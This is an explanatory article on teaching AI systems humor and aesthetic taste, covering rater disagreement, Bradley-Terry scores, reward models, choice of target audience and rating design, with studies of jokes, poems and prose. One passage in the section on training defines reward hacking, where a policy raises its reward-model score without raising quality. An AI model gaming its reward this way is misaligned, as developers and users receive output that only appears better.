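# Teaching AI Systems Humor and Aesthetic Taste: Human Panels, Model Judges and the Problem of Disagreement

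## Judging jokes, poems and pictures without a right answer

Developers train AI systems partly on human opinion. People mark which of a system's outputs they like, and the developers adjust the system to produce more like them. This method is hardest to apply to humor, poetry and pictures, because even people who share a language and a country laugh at different things. According to The Pudding, an online magazine, the most popular of six cartoon captions, "I've never seen a car this hot before", was funny to 30% of readers, and the least popular, "Check the oil", was funny to 16%. Nobody could show that the 70% who didn't laugh at the top caption were wrong.

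The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, and anyone who writes 398 is wrong. A programmer can test a sorting program by running it on a thousand lists and checking that each comes out in order. Answers like these have a ground truth, meaning anyone can check them without asking what people prefer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes answer checks in mathematics and unit tests in code as the standard source of reward in training, and notes that they support much longer training than human preferences do. No such check exists for a short story, so developers use judgments that people made under particular instructions and often in a hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may favor an answer because it is long, or because it sounds confident even though it is wrong.

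No caption is objectively correct, but a survey can confirm or refute a prediction about its readers, such as "About 30% of these readers will find this funny." Much of the work on machine taste therefore replaces questions about the joke with questions about its target audience, meaning the people the system should please or whose judgments it should predict. This helps only if the audience's answers reflect what its members like.

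### Why raters disagree

When two raters (people who score or compare outputs) disagree about a joke, the cause may be noise, a mistake or a difference of taste, and the data look the same in each case.

Noise includes answers from raters who clicked without reading and from raters who read carefully but had no view. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues the same people gave nearly unrelated answers months apart. The natural test is to show a rater the same item twice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a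 100-point scale. Purely random errors tend to cancel out in a large panel, but these errors were systematic, so adding more raters of the same kind would not have removed them. The ratings concerned harm, though, and the figures for jokes could be quite different.

A rating is a mistake if the rater would take it back once someone explained the joke. For example, someone might rate the joke "In my spare time, I help blind kids. I mean the verb, not the adjective" without realizing that "blind" can be a verb. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) let raters answer "I don't get it", which was separate from the lowest score for funniness. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of the same data, found that on one set of jokes women chose this answer for 7.35% of their ratings and men for 5.77%. But the 2021 project counted these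 answers as zeros when it averaged the scores, so the averages don't distinguish jokes that many people didn't understand from jokes that few people liked.

Raters also misread instructions. The 2021 project first asked whether a text was *meant* to be funny, and included obvious jokes as a check. It threw out 301 of 2,364 rating sessions because the rater had labeled fewer than 60% of these as jokes. Those raters had presumably answered whether they laughed instead.

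The remaining disagreement is about taste. On an offensiveness scale that runs to 5, women gave the joke about blind kids an average of 2.2 and men gave it 0.17. Women also found it less funny, and explaining the pun again would probably not bring the two groups' ratings together.

Raters often disagree for reasons other than taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections in which several raters had compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Over 75% of the disagreements involved causes such as length, complexity or a vague request. Aesthetic taste was a cause in 14% of disputes in one collection and 22% in the other. In one such dispute, raters chose between two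 recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) draws on the same work to put pure rater error at under a quarter of cases.

That is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as an error, but weaker evidence that the rest reflect stable taste, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. Even when two recipes give people good reasons to differ, a bored rater may choose between them at random, and only asking that rater the same question again would reveal it.

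Repeating questions also has limits because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, two raters may each answer consistently while using the same word for different things. If one takes the "better" poem to be the more moving and another the more skillful, both will pass a repeat test, even though they disagree partly about what the question means. The right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. A project can drop or re-ask a careless rater and rewrite a confusing question, but if it "corrects" a difference of taste, it deletes what it set out to measure. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the variation is systematic, since a model can learn a pattern in who likes what but cannot learn a random slip.

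### From votes to scores

The simplest way to collect opinions is to ask for a rating. Jester, a joke recommender from UC Berkeley, asked visitors to rate jokes from −10 to 10, and *SimBench* (2025) reuses the data. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem by asking only which of two outputs is better. The rating site for The New Yorker's weekly caption contest has tried both formats. NextML's *Crowdsourcing interface* gives the questions as "How funny is this caption?" and "Which of these two captions is funnier?" The answers can conflict, as psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher.

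Comparisons leave a pile of wins and losses. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer joke A to joke B. Solving for the gap gives

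$$s_A - s_B = \ln\left(\frac{60}{40}\right) \approx 0.41$$

A 50–50 split between two jokes gives a score gap of zero, and a 90–10 split gives a gap of about 2.2. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every joke's score doesn't change the predicted splits.

The formula is useful for pairs that nobody has compared. If B also beats a third joke, C, by 60 to 40, the gaps add up to about 0.81, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time. This saves a lot of work when there are thousands of jokes and a limited budget for raters. A computer finds the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable.

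Bradley-Terry's predictions can fail when a crowd's preferences run in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks three jokes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results. Bradley-Terry gives all three jokes the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair.

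### What one score leaves out

Even with only two jokes, the score gap of 0.41 can't be used to distinguish a crowd split into two firm camps from one whose members barely care. The first crowd might have 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B. The second might have 100 people who each have a 60% chance of picking A on any given day. If everyone votes once, A is expected to get 60 votes in both crowds, so the score gap is the same.

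Asking each person the same question again would distinguish the two crowds. In the crowd with firm camps, everyone would repeat their answer, while in the lukewarm crowd only about 52% would (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys formal results showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, but two per person can reveal the mix of types under fairly mild assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, in which raters must rank three or more outputs before hidden types can be identified. The results differ on how much extra information is enough, but under both, one vote per person is too little.

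Plain Bradley-Terry treats all raters as interchangeable. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants that estimate each rater's reliability and give erratic raters less weight. These variants deal with noise but still assume one true ranking, so a person who consistently loves what the majority dislikes can look just like a person who is not paying attention.

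The single score also ignores how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a freely fitted score for each output, Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by how often they would beat a randomly drawn rival. A joke that wins 55% of its comparisons because people mildly prefer it therefore outranks one that wins 50% because half the audience loves it and the other half hates it. That might be a fair rule for a caption contest with one winner, but using the formula still means making a choice about whose enjoyment counts.

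### From scores to a trained model

Bradley-Terry can score only the jokes that raters have compared. To score a new one, developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number *r* instead of text. Each training example holds a prompt, the output that a rater preferred and the output that the rater rejected. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

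$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

If the reward model scores both outputs equally, the loss is about 0.69. If it scores the preferred output 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores that output 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Nobody has to supply a correct score, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns choices into numbers.

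Developers often keep only the majority's choice, which gives a 60–40 split the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels favored one answer about as decisively on pairs that had divided the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this.

A developer can instead use an ordinary language model as a model judge, either asking it which of two jokes is better or giving it a story and a rubric, a written list of qualities to check. This requires no preference data, but the judgments reflect whatever taste the model already has. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), models trained on people's pairwise choices predicted those choices more reliably than a language model asked only "which joke is better?" As Baldo and colleagues point out, a rubric rewards only what its writers thought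 to include, while a reward model can learn qualities that its raters could recognize but not name. A reward model can also learn its raters' bad habits.

Once a reward model or a model judge is in place, the main training can start. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to one prompt, and the reward model or judge scores each one. Suppose four jokes score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so training makes the last joke more likely, makes the first less likely and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. Baldo and colleagues used groups of 16 responses and repeated the cycle for 200 steps. When the scores come from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

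Left to itself, the policy would chase the score anywhere, including into strange text that no rater ever saw and that the reward model happens to overrate. (Raising the score without raising the quality is called reward hacking.) The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

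KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward the reward, and a large β means a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The best possible policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model tells jokes A and B, with their gap of 0.41, equally often. At β = 1 the trained policy tells A 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 5 the share is 88%, and at β = 10 it is 98%. So a mild majority preference can lead the model to almost never tell the other joke, even when neither the reward model nor the raters have made a mistake. The drift penalty limits this effect,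 but it also restrains useful changes, and it doesn't depend on how many people preferred B.

### Why researchers test on jokes and art

Humor and art are good test cases because disagreement appears even in small studies. In the 2021 joke project, raters agreed well on whether a text was a joke (0.736, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on how funny it was (0.124). In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of them, when about 25% would be expected by chance. A method that assumes one right answer does no harm in arithmetic, where the assumption is true, but it will quickly run into trouble with humor and art.

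The stakes are also usually low. A bad pun does little harm, so researchers can show volunteers hundreds of puns, including bad ones. In *HumorRank* (2026), three master's students rated 90 pairs of jokes without pay. The stakes are higher for jokes about religion or disability, as the offense ratings show.

Anyone can also spot a failure, such as a joke with no punchline or ten poems in a row that end on the same image. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model for clinical counseling, where a lay reader might well miss a harmful reply, and the preference data came from clinical psychologists. It is harder to judge a case where a model's choice merely differs from a rater's, since the model may be wrong about the audience or the rater may be an unusual member of it.

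## Choosing whose taste to learn

Developers have to define a model's audience before anyone can say that the model has misjudged it. They have four main options: a general crowd, experts, a defined group such as the readers of one country, or a single person. They need to choose before they collect any ratings, because the choice determines whom they recruit and can reverse the results.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three sets of judges then scored the stories for creativity on a five-point scale:

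| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Training on the experts' scores would push a system toward the kind of story that people wrote, while the lay readers' scores would push it away from it. The scores from the language models used as judges leaned the same way as the lay readers' scores, but more strongly.

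*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish fiction, recommends using experts and general readers together. That can work if a project keeps the two groups' scores separate. Averaging the scores in the table would give both kinds of story about 3.0, making it look as though nobody had a preference.

### Why experts and lay readers disagree

The expert and lay panels preferred different stories. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed more in meaning from others on the same three words. Lay readers scored those stories lower and preferred stories that used more distinct words, and these stories tended to be longer. The models' stories had a lot in common. They used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories by people.

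The experts had more chance to notice this because each read all 431 stories, whereas the average lay reader saw about 14 (96 people rated 273 stories, and each story received five ratings). A phrase that seems fine once can be tiresome by the tenth time. So the experts' verdict may owe as much to having read every story as to their training, which was modest. They were two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience.

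The experts also correctly identified whether a story was written by a human or a machine 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the lay readers. A judge who recognizes a machine's story may mark it down for that reason alone.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found an effect of this kind in 2024, with poems. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), they had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept its first five attempts at each, regardless of quality. They mixed these with real poems, which 696 people then rated in three groups, according to Nature Asia. One group was told the poems were by AI, one was told they were by people, and one was told nothing. The first group gave lower ratings than the second, whoever had actually written the poems. But the group that was told nothing preferred the imitations. In a separate experiment,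 Upworthy reports, 1,634 readers guessed who had written each poem and got 46% right, slightly below chance.

Newspapers reported that people preferred ChatGPT's verse. The participants knew little about poetry, and 90.4% of them read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery attribute the preference to the imitations being easier to understand. Davis, a computer scientist, agrees. He finds the imitations banal but thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer a cheery, shallow poem. He also found that a crude rule based on stanzas and rhyme schemes identifies the author correctly for about 88% of the poems, so readers who knew what to look for could have identified the authors much more accurately. The study had no expert panel, so the conflict between its readers' preferences and the poets' reputations is only indirect evidence about what experts would have chosen.

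*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compared the prose preferences of trained writers and general readers. The participants were 28 writers from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Both groups of participants then read a human passage beside an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was "better written overall".

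The researchers report odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favors the human text. When the models worked from instructions and sample passages, MFA readers preferred the human text, with a ratio of 0.13, while general readers preferred the AI text, with a ratio of 1.82. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Both groups preferred the AI text from these copies, with ratios of 1.87 for MFA readers and 5.42 for general readers. MFA readers chose the AI passage in about 58% of comparisons, and general readers chose it in about 70%.

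So the experts did not dislike everything a machine had written. Chakrabarty and colleagues think the extra training removed habits, such as clichés, that had put the MFA readers off. Clichés explained only about 16% of the link between how machine-like a text was and how much the MFA readers disliked it, so most of what bothered them remains unidentified. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the results are better evidence about readers than about current AI.

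### What a crowd has in common

The MFA readers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On the writing quality of the first set of passages, agreement was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08, barely above chance, among general readers. After the extra training, it was 0.67 and 0.12. Expert panels therefore seem to produce less noisy data, and they can be smaller. Chakrabarty and colleagues needed only three MFA readers per pair, compared with about 20 general readers. But the MFA readers' agreement could partly reflect what writing programs teach, since they had similar training and had also written the human passages, though none judged their own.

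Experts also cost more. The MFA readers earned $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. A crowd's taste is the natural target for a product that many different people will use, and the general readers in this study resemble book buyers more closely than the MFA readers do.

An old experiment suggests that a crowd can have a taste to learn even when agreement is as low as 0.08. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave about 100 literature students 13 poems without the poets' names. He concluded from their comments, without doing any statistics, that he had received a hundred different verdicts. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes a later reanalysis, along with new studies using the same poems, that found significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales and very high agreement on how much people liked each poem. Readers whose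 comments seem to have nothing in common may still share preferences on average, and a large enough panel can detect them.

Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the same experiment, in which the students praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes and showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought they couldn't tell a good poem from a bad one. A developer who trains on a crowd's ratings has to accept the crowd's preferences, even when it prefers the worse poem.

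### Can one person's taste be better than another's?

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume takes Orwell's side. He points out that people stop treating all tastes as equally right when two writers differ enough in quality. For example, anyone who put John Ogilby, a minor poet, on a level with Milton would seem absurd. Hume uses this to answer the view that nobody can be wrong about beauty because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself.

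Hume thought some people are better than others at noticing what is in a work. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good except for a hint of leather, and the other says it is good except for a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume says a good critic needs this sensitivity, along with practice, experience comparing many works, good sense and freedom from prejudice. He considers such critics rare and takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

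Parts of Hume's account can be tested. The experts who could tell machine stories from human ones had detected a real difference, like Hume's wine tasters who tasted the key in the barrel. They had also read 431 stories, so they had made the kind of comparisons Hume asks for. Practice also seems to change how people read. In *Reading Russian poetry*, an eye-tracking study, novices sped up as they went through the poems, while poets kept a steady pace.

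Good critics are hard to identify without already knowing which works are good. Hume raises this objection himself and replies that whether someone has good sense or a sensitive palate is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. A more serious problem, at least for someone building a product, is that the key proves there was leather in the wine but not that leather makes wine worse, and a drinker who can't taste it has lost nothing. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner, but he insists that delicate taste in wit or beauty is always worth having because it brings the finest pleasures.

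If he is right that lay readers would come to share the experts' preferences with enough practice, then expert ratings predict what those readers would enjoy later, and an expert panel is a sensible target even for a lay audience. If practice merely replaces one taste with another, expert ratings are a good guide only to what experts like. Testing this would require following lay readers as they gained experience, but the story and prose studies measured preferences at only one point in time.

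In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an extract from the *Critique of Judgement*, Immanuel Kant distinguishes calling something pleasant from calling it beautiful. Someone who calls Canary wine pleasant will readily accept the correction "pleasant to me". But Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a poem "beautiful for me", because a person who calls something beautiful demands that everyone else agree. The speaker may know that most people disagree and still think they ought to agree. Kant's reason is that pleasure in beauty doesn't depend on any private interest, such as wanting to own the thing, so the speaker assumes that everyone has the same grounds for it. Later sections of the *Critique* base the demand on the idea of a "common sense".

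Kant concedes that people who seem to meet his conditions still disagree, and no test shows whether a rater's pleasure is free of private interest. Of the four targets, the general crowd is closest to his view, since the claim covers everybody. But a poll can't settle the claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones, and Kant would give that majority no more authority than the minority.

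His distinction does matter for how developers word their questions. Readers asked "Which did you enjoy more?" report their own reaction, while readers asked "Which is better written?" make a judgment meant to hold for others too. The same person can sincerely give opposite answers to the two. Davis accepts that a reader may reasonably prefer a cheery imitation of a Whitman poem, though he calls the real poem far better. The general readers who chose AI prose were answering the second question, so their choices can't be explained as a liking for something they knew to be worse.

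Many people today would say that neither side of such a dispute has to be wrong. In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper from the early 2000s, Max Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well, and neither would improve her view by changing it.

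Kölbel then gives a short argument that this is impossible:

1. Either Matisse is better than Picasso or he isn't.
2. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue.
3. If he isn't, Olivia believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, so one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel defends a form of relativism in which the truth of a judgment of taste can depend on the perspective of the person judging. He wants to keep the disagreement between Olivia and Felicity. If Olivia meant only that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity meant only that she doesn't, both would be right, but they wouldn't be disagreeing, just as two people who give different birthdays aren't.

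Zouhar (2014), in *In Search of Faultless Disagreement*, examines three notions of disagreement and doubts that any of them could let both sides be correct. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) replies that the conflict is between preferences, which can be incompatible without either being false. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, had already argued that faultless disagreement doesn't rule out a realist account of taste.

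If Olivia and Felicity are both blameless, a developer has no justification for correcting one's rating with the other's, and the average describes neither person's taste. That favors learning one person's taste, or the taste of a group that shares a standard. A person's rating can still be mistaken, even as a report of their own taste. Kölbel notes that a man who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about how pretty he finds her, and a reader who skimmed a story can make a similar mistake in rating it.

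### Groups and cultures

A group can be as broad as a country or as narrow as fans of Oogiri, a Japanese game of comic answers to a prompt. Groups are attractive targets because their members share references and customs that a worldwide crowd doesn't. Though he trusted critics, Hume thought that comedy in particular doesn't transfer easily between cultures. He says English and French audiences don't enjoy plays by Terence or Machiavelli in which the central woman never appears on stage, as the reserve of the ancient Greeks and modern Italians required. He considers this a difference in taste for which nobody is to blame.

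This is one man's observation about theatergoers, and the reader studies can't quantify it. The lay judges of the five-sentence stories all lived in the UK, and the general readers of the literary passages came from the US and the UK, so the results could differ in Lagos or Seoul.

Low ratings from abroad also don't distinguish readers who missed a joke from readers who understood it and weren't amused. The joke about a man who stares at a carton of orange juice because the label says "concentrate" makes no sense to anyone who has never seen the word on a carton. Hume recognizes both kinds of reader. He thinks a common audience can't get past unfamiliar customs, while an educated reader understands why a princess in an ancient poem carries water from the spring but is still less moved by the scene than by one from his own time.

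Suppose 60 of 100 readers in Britain find the juice joke funny, but only 30 of 100 in another country do. Suppose also that all the British readers understood the pun, but only 60 of the others did. Of those 60, 30 were amused, or 50%. Counting only readers who understood the pun therefore reduces the apparent difference in taste from 30 percentage points to 10.

Even the remaining ten points are uncertain, because foreigners who know what British juice cartons look like may be unusual in other ways, perhaps from having lived in Britain. It would be better to divide the foreign readers at random and tell half of them about the label before they read the joke, since explaining a pun afterward tends to spoil it. The label should be mixed in with other facts so that it doesn't give the joke away. If ratings are higher in that half, the missing reference was part of the problem, and a system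 could fix it by substituting a local one. The system would need a different joke if ratings stayed low among readers who understood this one.

Group targets can also go wrong when a demographic label is assumed to describe each member's taste. Women won't all laugh at the same things, nor will Koreans, and a group average hides these differences just as a crowd average does.

### Who tells the joke, and to whom

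Even a well-chosen group may react differently to the same words depending on who says them. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five language models, not human audiences, by changing only the identities involved.

In the first experiment, the models were asked for jokes that one kind of person might tell about another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when a wealthy speaker mocked the poor than when a poor speaker mocked the wealthy. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points.

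Next, Kim and colleagues gave the models finished jokes and asked what the speaker intended. For jokes that didn't mention anyone's identity, the models judged the intent malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told the joke to a physically disabled listener, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. There was also a difference when the joke insulted a third group. The models judged a joke about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told it to a Black listener, and 44.3% of the time when a Black speaker told it to a White listener.

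Finally, the models replied as the listener, and GPT-4o scored how warmly they responded to the joke. In one comparison, speaker and listener differed on ten traits, such as sex, race and wealth. GPT-4o's own replies averaged 2.5 out of 5 when the speaker belonged to the more privileged groups and 4.1 when the listener did. The models usually responded most warmly when speaker and listener were friends.

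Kim and colleagues object to the models' confidence, since the models rarely chose "uncertain" even when they had almost no information about the situation. They don't argue that a fair model should treat every swap the same. Real listeners may well care who is talking, because the same words can mean different things from different people. Without human listeners' reactions for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models exaggerated a real pattern or reproduced it accurately. That is a good reason not to have a language model play the members of a group and treat its replies as their opinions.

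It also shows a gap in most joke ratings, including those from the 2021 project that supplied many of Kim and colleagues' jokes. Raters in that project saw a line of text with no speaker. A system that writes a wedding speech or a message to an employee has to account for how a joke will sound from that speaker to those listeners, and a score for the text alone doesn't measure that.

### One person's taste

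The narrowest option is to learn a single user's taste. This avoids averaging and suits the differences that Hume calls innocent, such as preferring ornament to simplicity. He says people choose a favorite author as they choose a friend.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) trained a separate model for each of 101 readers to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher. The readers came from five earlier studies, which covered 1,471 stories. The models used 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varied.

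The researchers used software to group readers by which features mattered to them, without telling it who was an expert. It found two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and elaborate sentences, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and shifts in emotion. This suggests that groups could be defined by how people judge instead of by their age or nationality. But the experts and lay readers had rated different collections of stories on different scales, so the clusters may partly reflect what each group happened to read. Having both groups rate the same stories on the same scale would show whether they do.

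The main obstacle to learning one person's taste is a shortage of data. Marco and colleagues got more examples from their data by turning ratings into comparisons between pairs of stories. A reader who gives 20 stories 20 different scores yields 190 pairs, since each story can be compared with 19 others. But the pairs come from only 20 opinions, and if the reader was distracted during one story, 19 of the pairs are suspect. A model of one person may learn that lapse as a preference, whereas averaging many readers' scores can reduce its effect.

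A personal target also doesn't work when everyone must get the same thing, as with a magazine cover. People's tastes change, too. Hume suggests that a reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A model that learns a user's taste once and never updates it will make worse recommendations as that taste changes.

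## Collecting ratings and measuring disagreement

After choosing an audience, researchers have to collect ratings from a sample of it, and small decisions about how they do this can change the results. They must decide whether raters score jokes one at a time or compare them in pairs, how many people judge each joke, and what to tell raters about its author. They then have to work out how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste.

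### Scores, comparisons and ties

SemEval, a yearly series of contests for language software, has tried both formats for humor. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) used graded scores for news headlines that people had made funny with a short edit, because a yes-or-no label can't record how funny a text is. The 2026 contest, Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate (MWAHAHA), used pairwise comparisons, in which raters saw two jokes written for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. The rules in *MWAHAHA* (2025) required each system to write jokes that included two rarely combined words or related to a given headline, which made it hard to copy a joke from the web.

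A comparison of two jokes records which is funnier but not whether either is funny. Two systems can split the votes evenly whether their jokes are terrible or brilliant. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used votes from Humor Arena, a site that gathered 2,543 votes in 391 sessions and also lets people answer "both good" or "both bad". But they discarded the "both" votes before training their model of the audience, so it learned which jokes win but not whether the winners were any good.

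How a rating form handles ties also affects how large a preference appears. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer joke A, 20 prefer joke B and 40 can't choose. If the form has a tie button, the result is 40–20 with 40 ties. If it forces a choice, the undecided raters will split roughly evenly and the result will be about 60–40. If it lets them skip the pair, A wins 67% of the remaining votes. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the jokes is 0.41 with forced choices and 0.69 with skips, although the raters' opinions are the same.

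Voters in the 2026 contest could skip, and the organizers did not count skips, according to MWAHAHA's *Results*. In the trial round, they also recorded a tie whenever two systems produced identical text. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports that this was common among submissions from the same participant.

Anyone on the internet except the entrants could vote, and the organizers added paid raters recruited through Prolific. In *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* (2026), Luis Chiruzzo, one of the organizers, told entrants that the rankings would stay hidden during the voting because a surge of votes could change them suddenly. These precautions make cheating harder, but they don't define a target audience, so the final ranking reflects the tastes of the people who chose to vote and the raters Prolific supplied.

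Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams took part in the contest. The organizers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and estimated its uncertainty by recomputing the ratings on many random resamples. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first in English with a rating of 1041 and a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064. That interval is 55 points wide, and on the contest's chess-style scale, a system rated 55 points above another should win about 58% of the time. Systems that the votes couldn't separate shared a rank, and the organizers' own baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every subtask. Castro and colleagues conclude that elaborate methods still add little. The votes are consistent with that, but intervals this wide could also hide a modest real advantage.

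The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Nine systems make 36 pairs for every prompt. *HumorRank* used model judges to test a schedule with fewer comparisons, which matches systems of similar standing, as a chess tournament does. With 12 pairs per prompt, the top system and the bottom two kept their places. With eight, one system fell from third to sixth on one set of prompts.

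### Order and authorship

Some raters favor whichever text is on the left, particularly when they are tired or don't care. Suppose 20% of votes go to the left-hand joke regardless of content, and the other votes favor joke A by 70 to 30. If A is always on the left, it gets 76% of the vote. If A appears on each side equally often, it gets 66%. Randomizing the sides keeps either joke from gaining an advantage, but it doesn't restore the true 70%, because the careless votes still pull the result toward 50%.

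Projects should also shuffle the order of the questions separately for each rater. Otherwise raters will always be tired when they reach the same few jokes, and the low scores that result will make those jokes seem worse than they are.

The poetry experiment in the previous section suggested that readers mark a text down when they think a machine wrote it. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured this with much tighter controls. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that tells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the basic story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a named style.

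Each person judged five pairs, with the order and the sides randomized. About a third of the participants saw only "A" and "B", a third saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that credited Queneau's passage to GPT-4 and GPT-4's to Queneau. Nobody took part in more than one condition, so people in the unlabeled group had no hint that AI was involved. The figures show how often each kind of judge chose GPT-4's passage:

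| Labels | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The text was the same in every row, so only the labels can explain the differences. Swapping them moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, enough to reverse the apparent winner, and the models' choices by 34.3. In a further experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the average shift was 25.8 points, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4's writing. A project that compares human and machine writing therefore needs to hide who wrote each passage from its model judges as well as its human raters.

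Haverals and Martin asked which passage fit a style better, which tests judgments of skill more than enjoyment. Labels might have a larger or smaller effect on which passage people like. Hiding the author isn't always right, either. If a greeting-card company has to print "written by AI" on its cards, it needs to predict how customers will react to the cards with that label, and ratings of unlabeled cards will probably overstate how much customers will like them.

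### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which all the raters gave the same answer. The three raters in *HumorGen* were unanimous on 19 of their 60 pairs of jokes, or 31.7%. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on 15 pairs on average, or 25%, since all three would pick the left joke one time in eight and the right joke equally often. They would have reached 19 or more about 15% of the time. The votes are therefore weak evidence that the three raters shared any taste.

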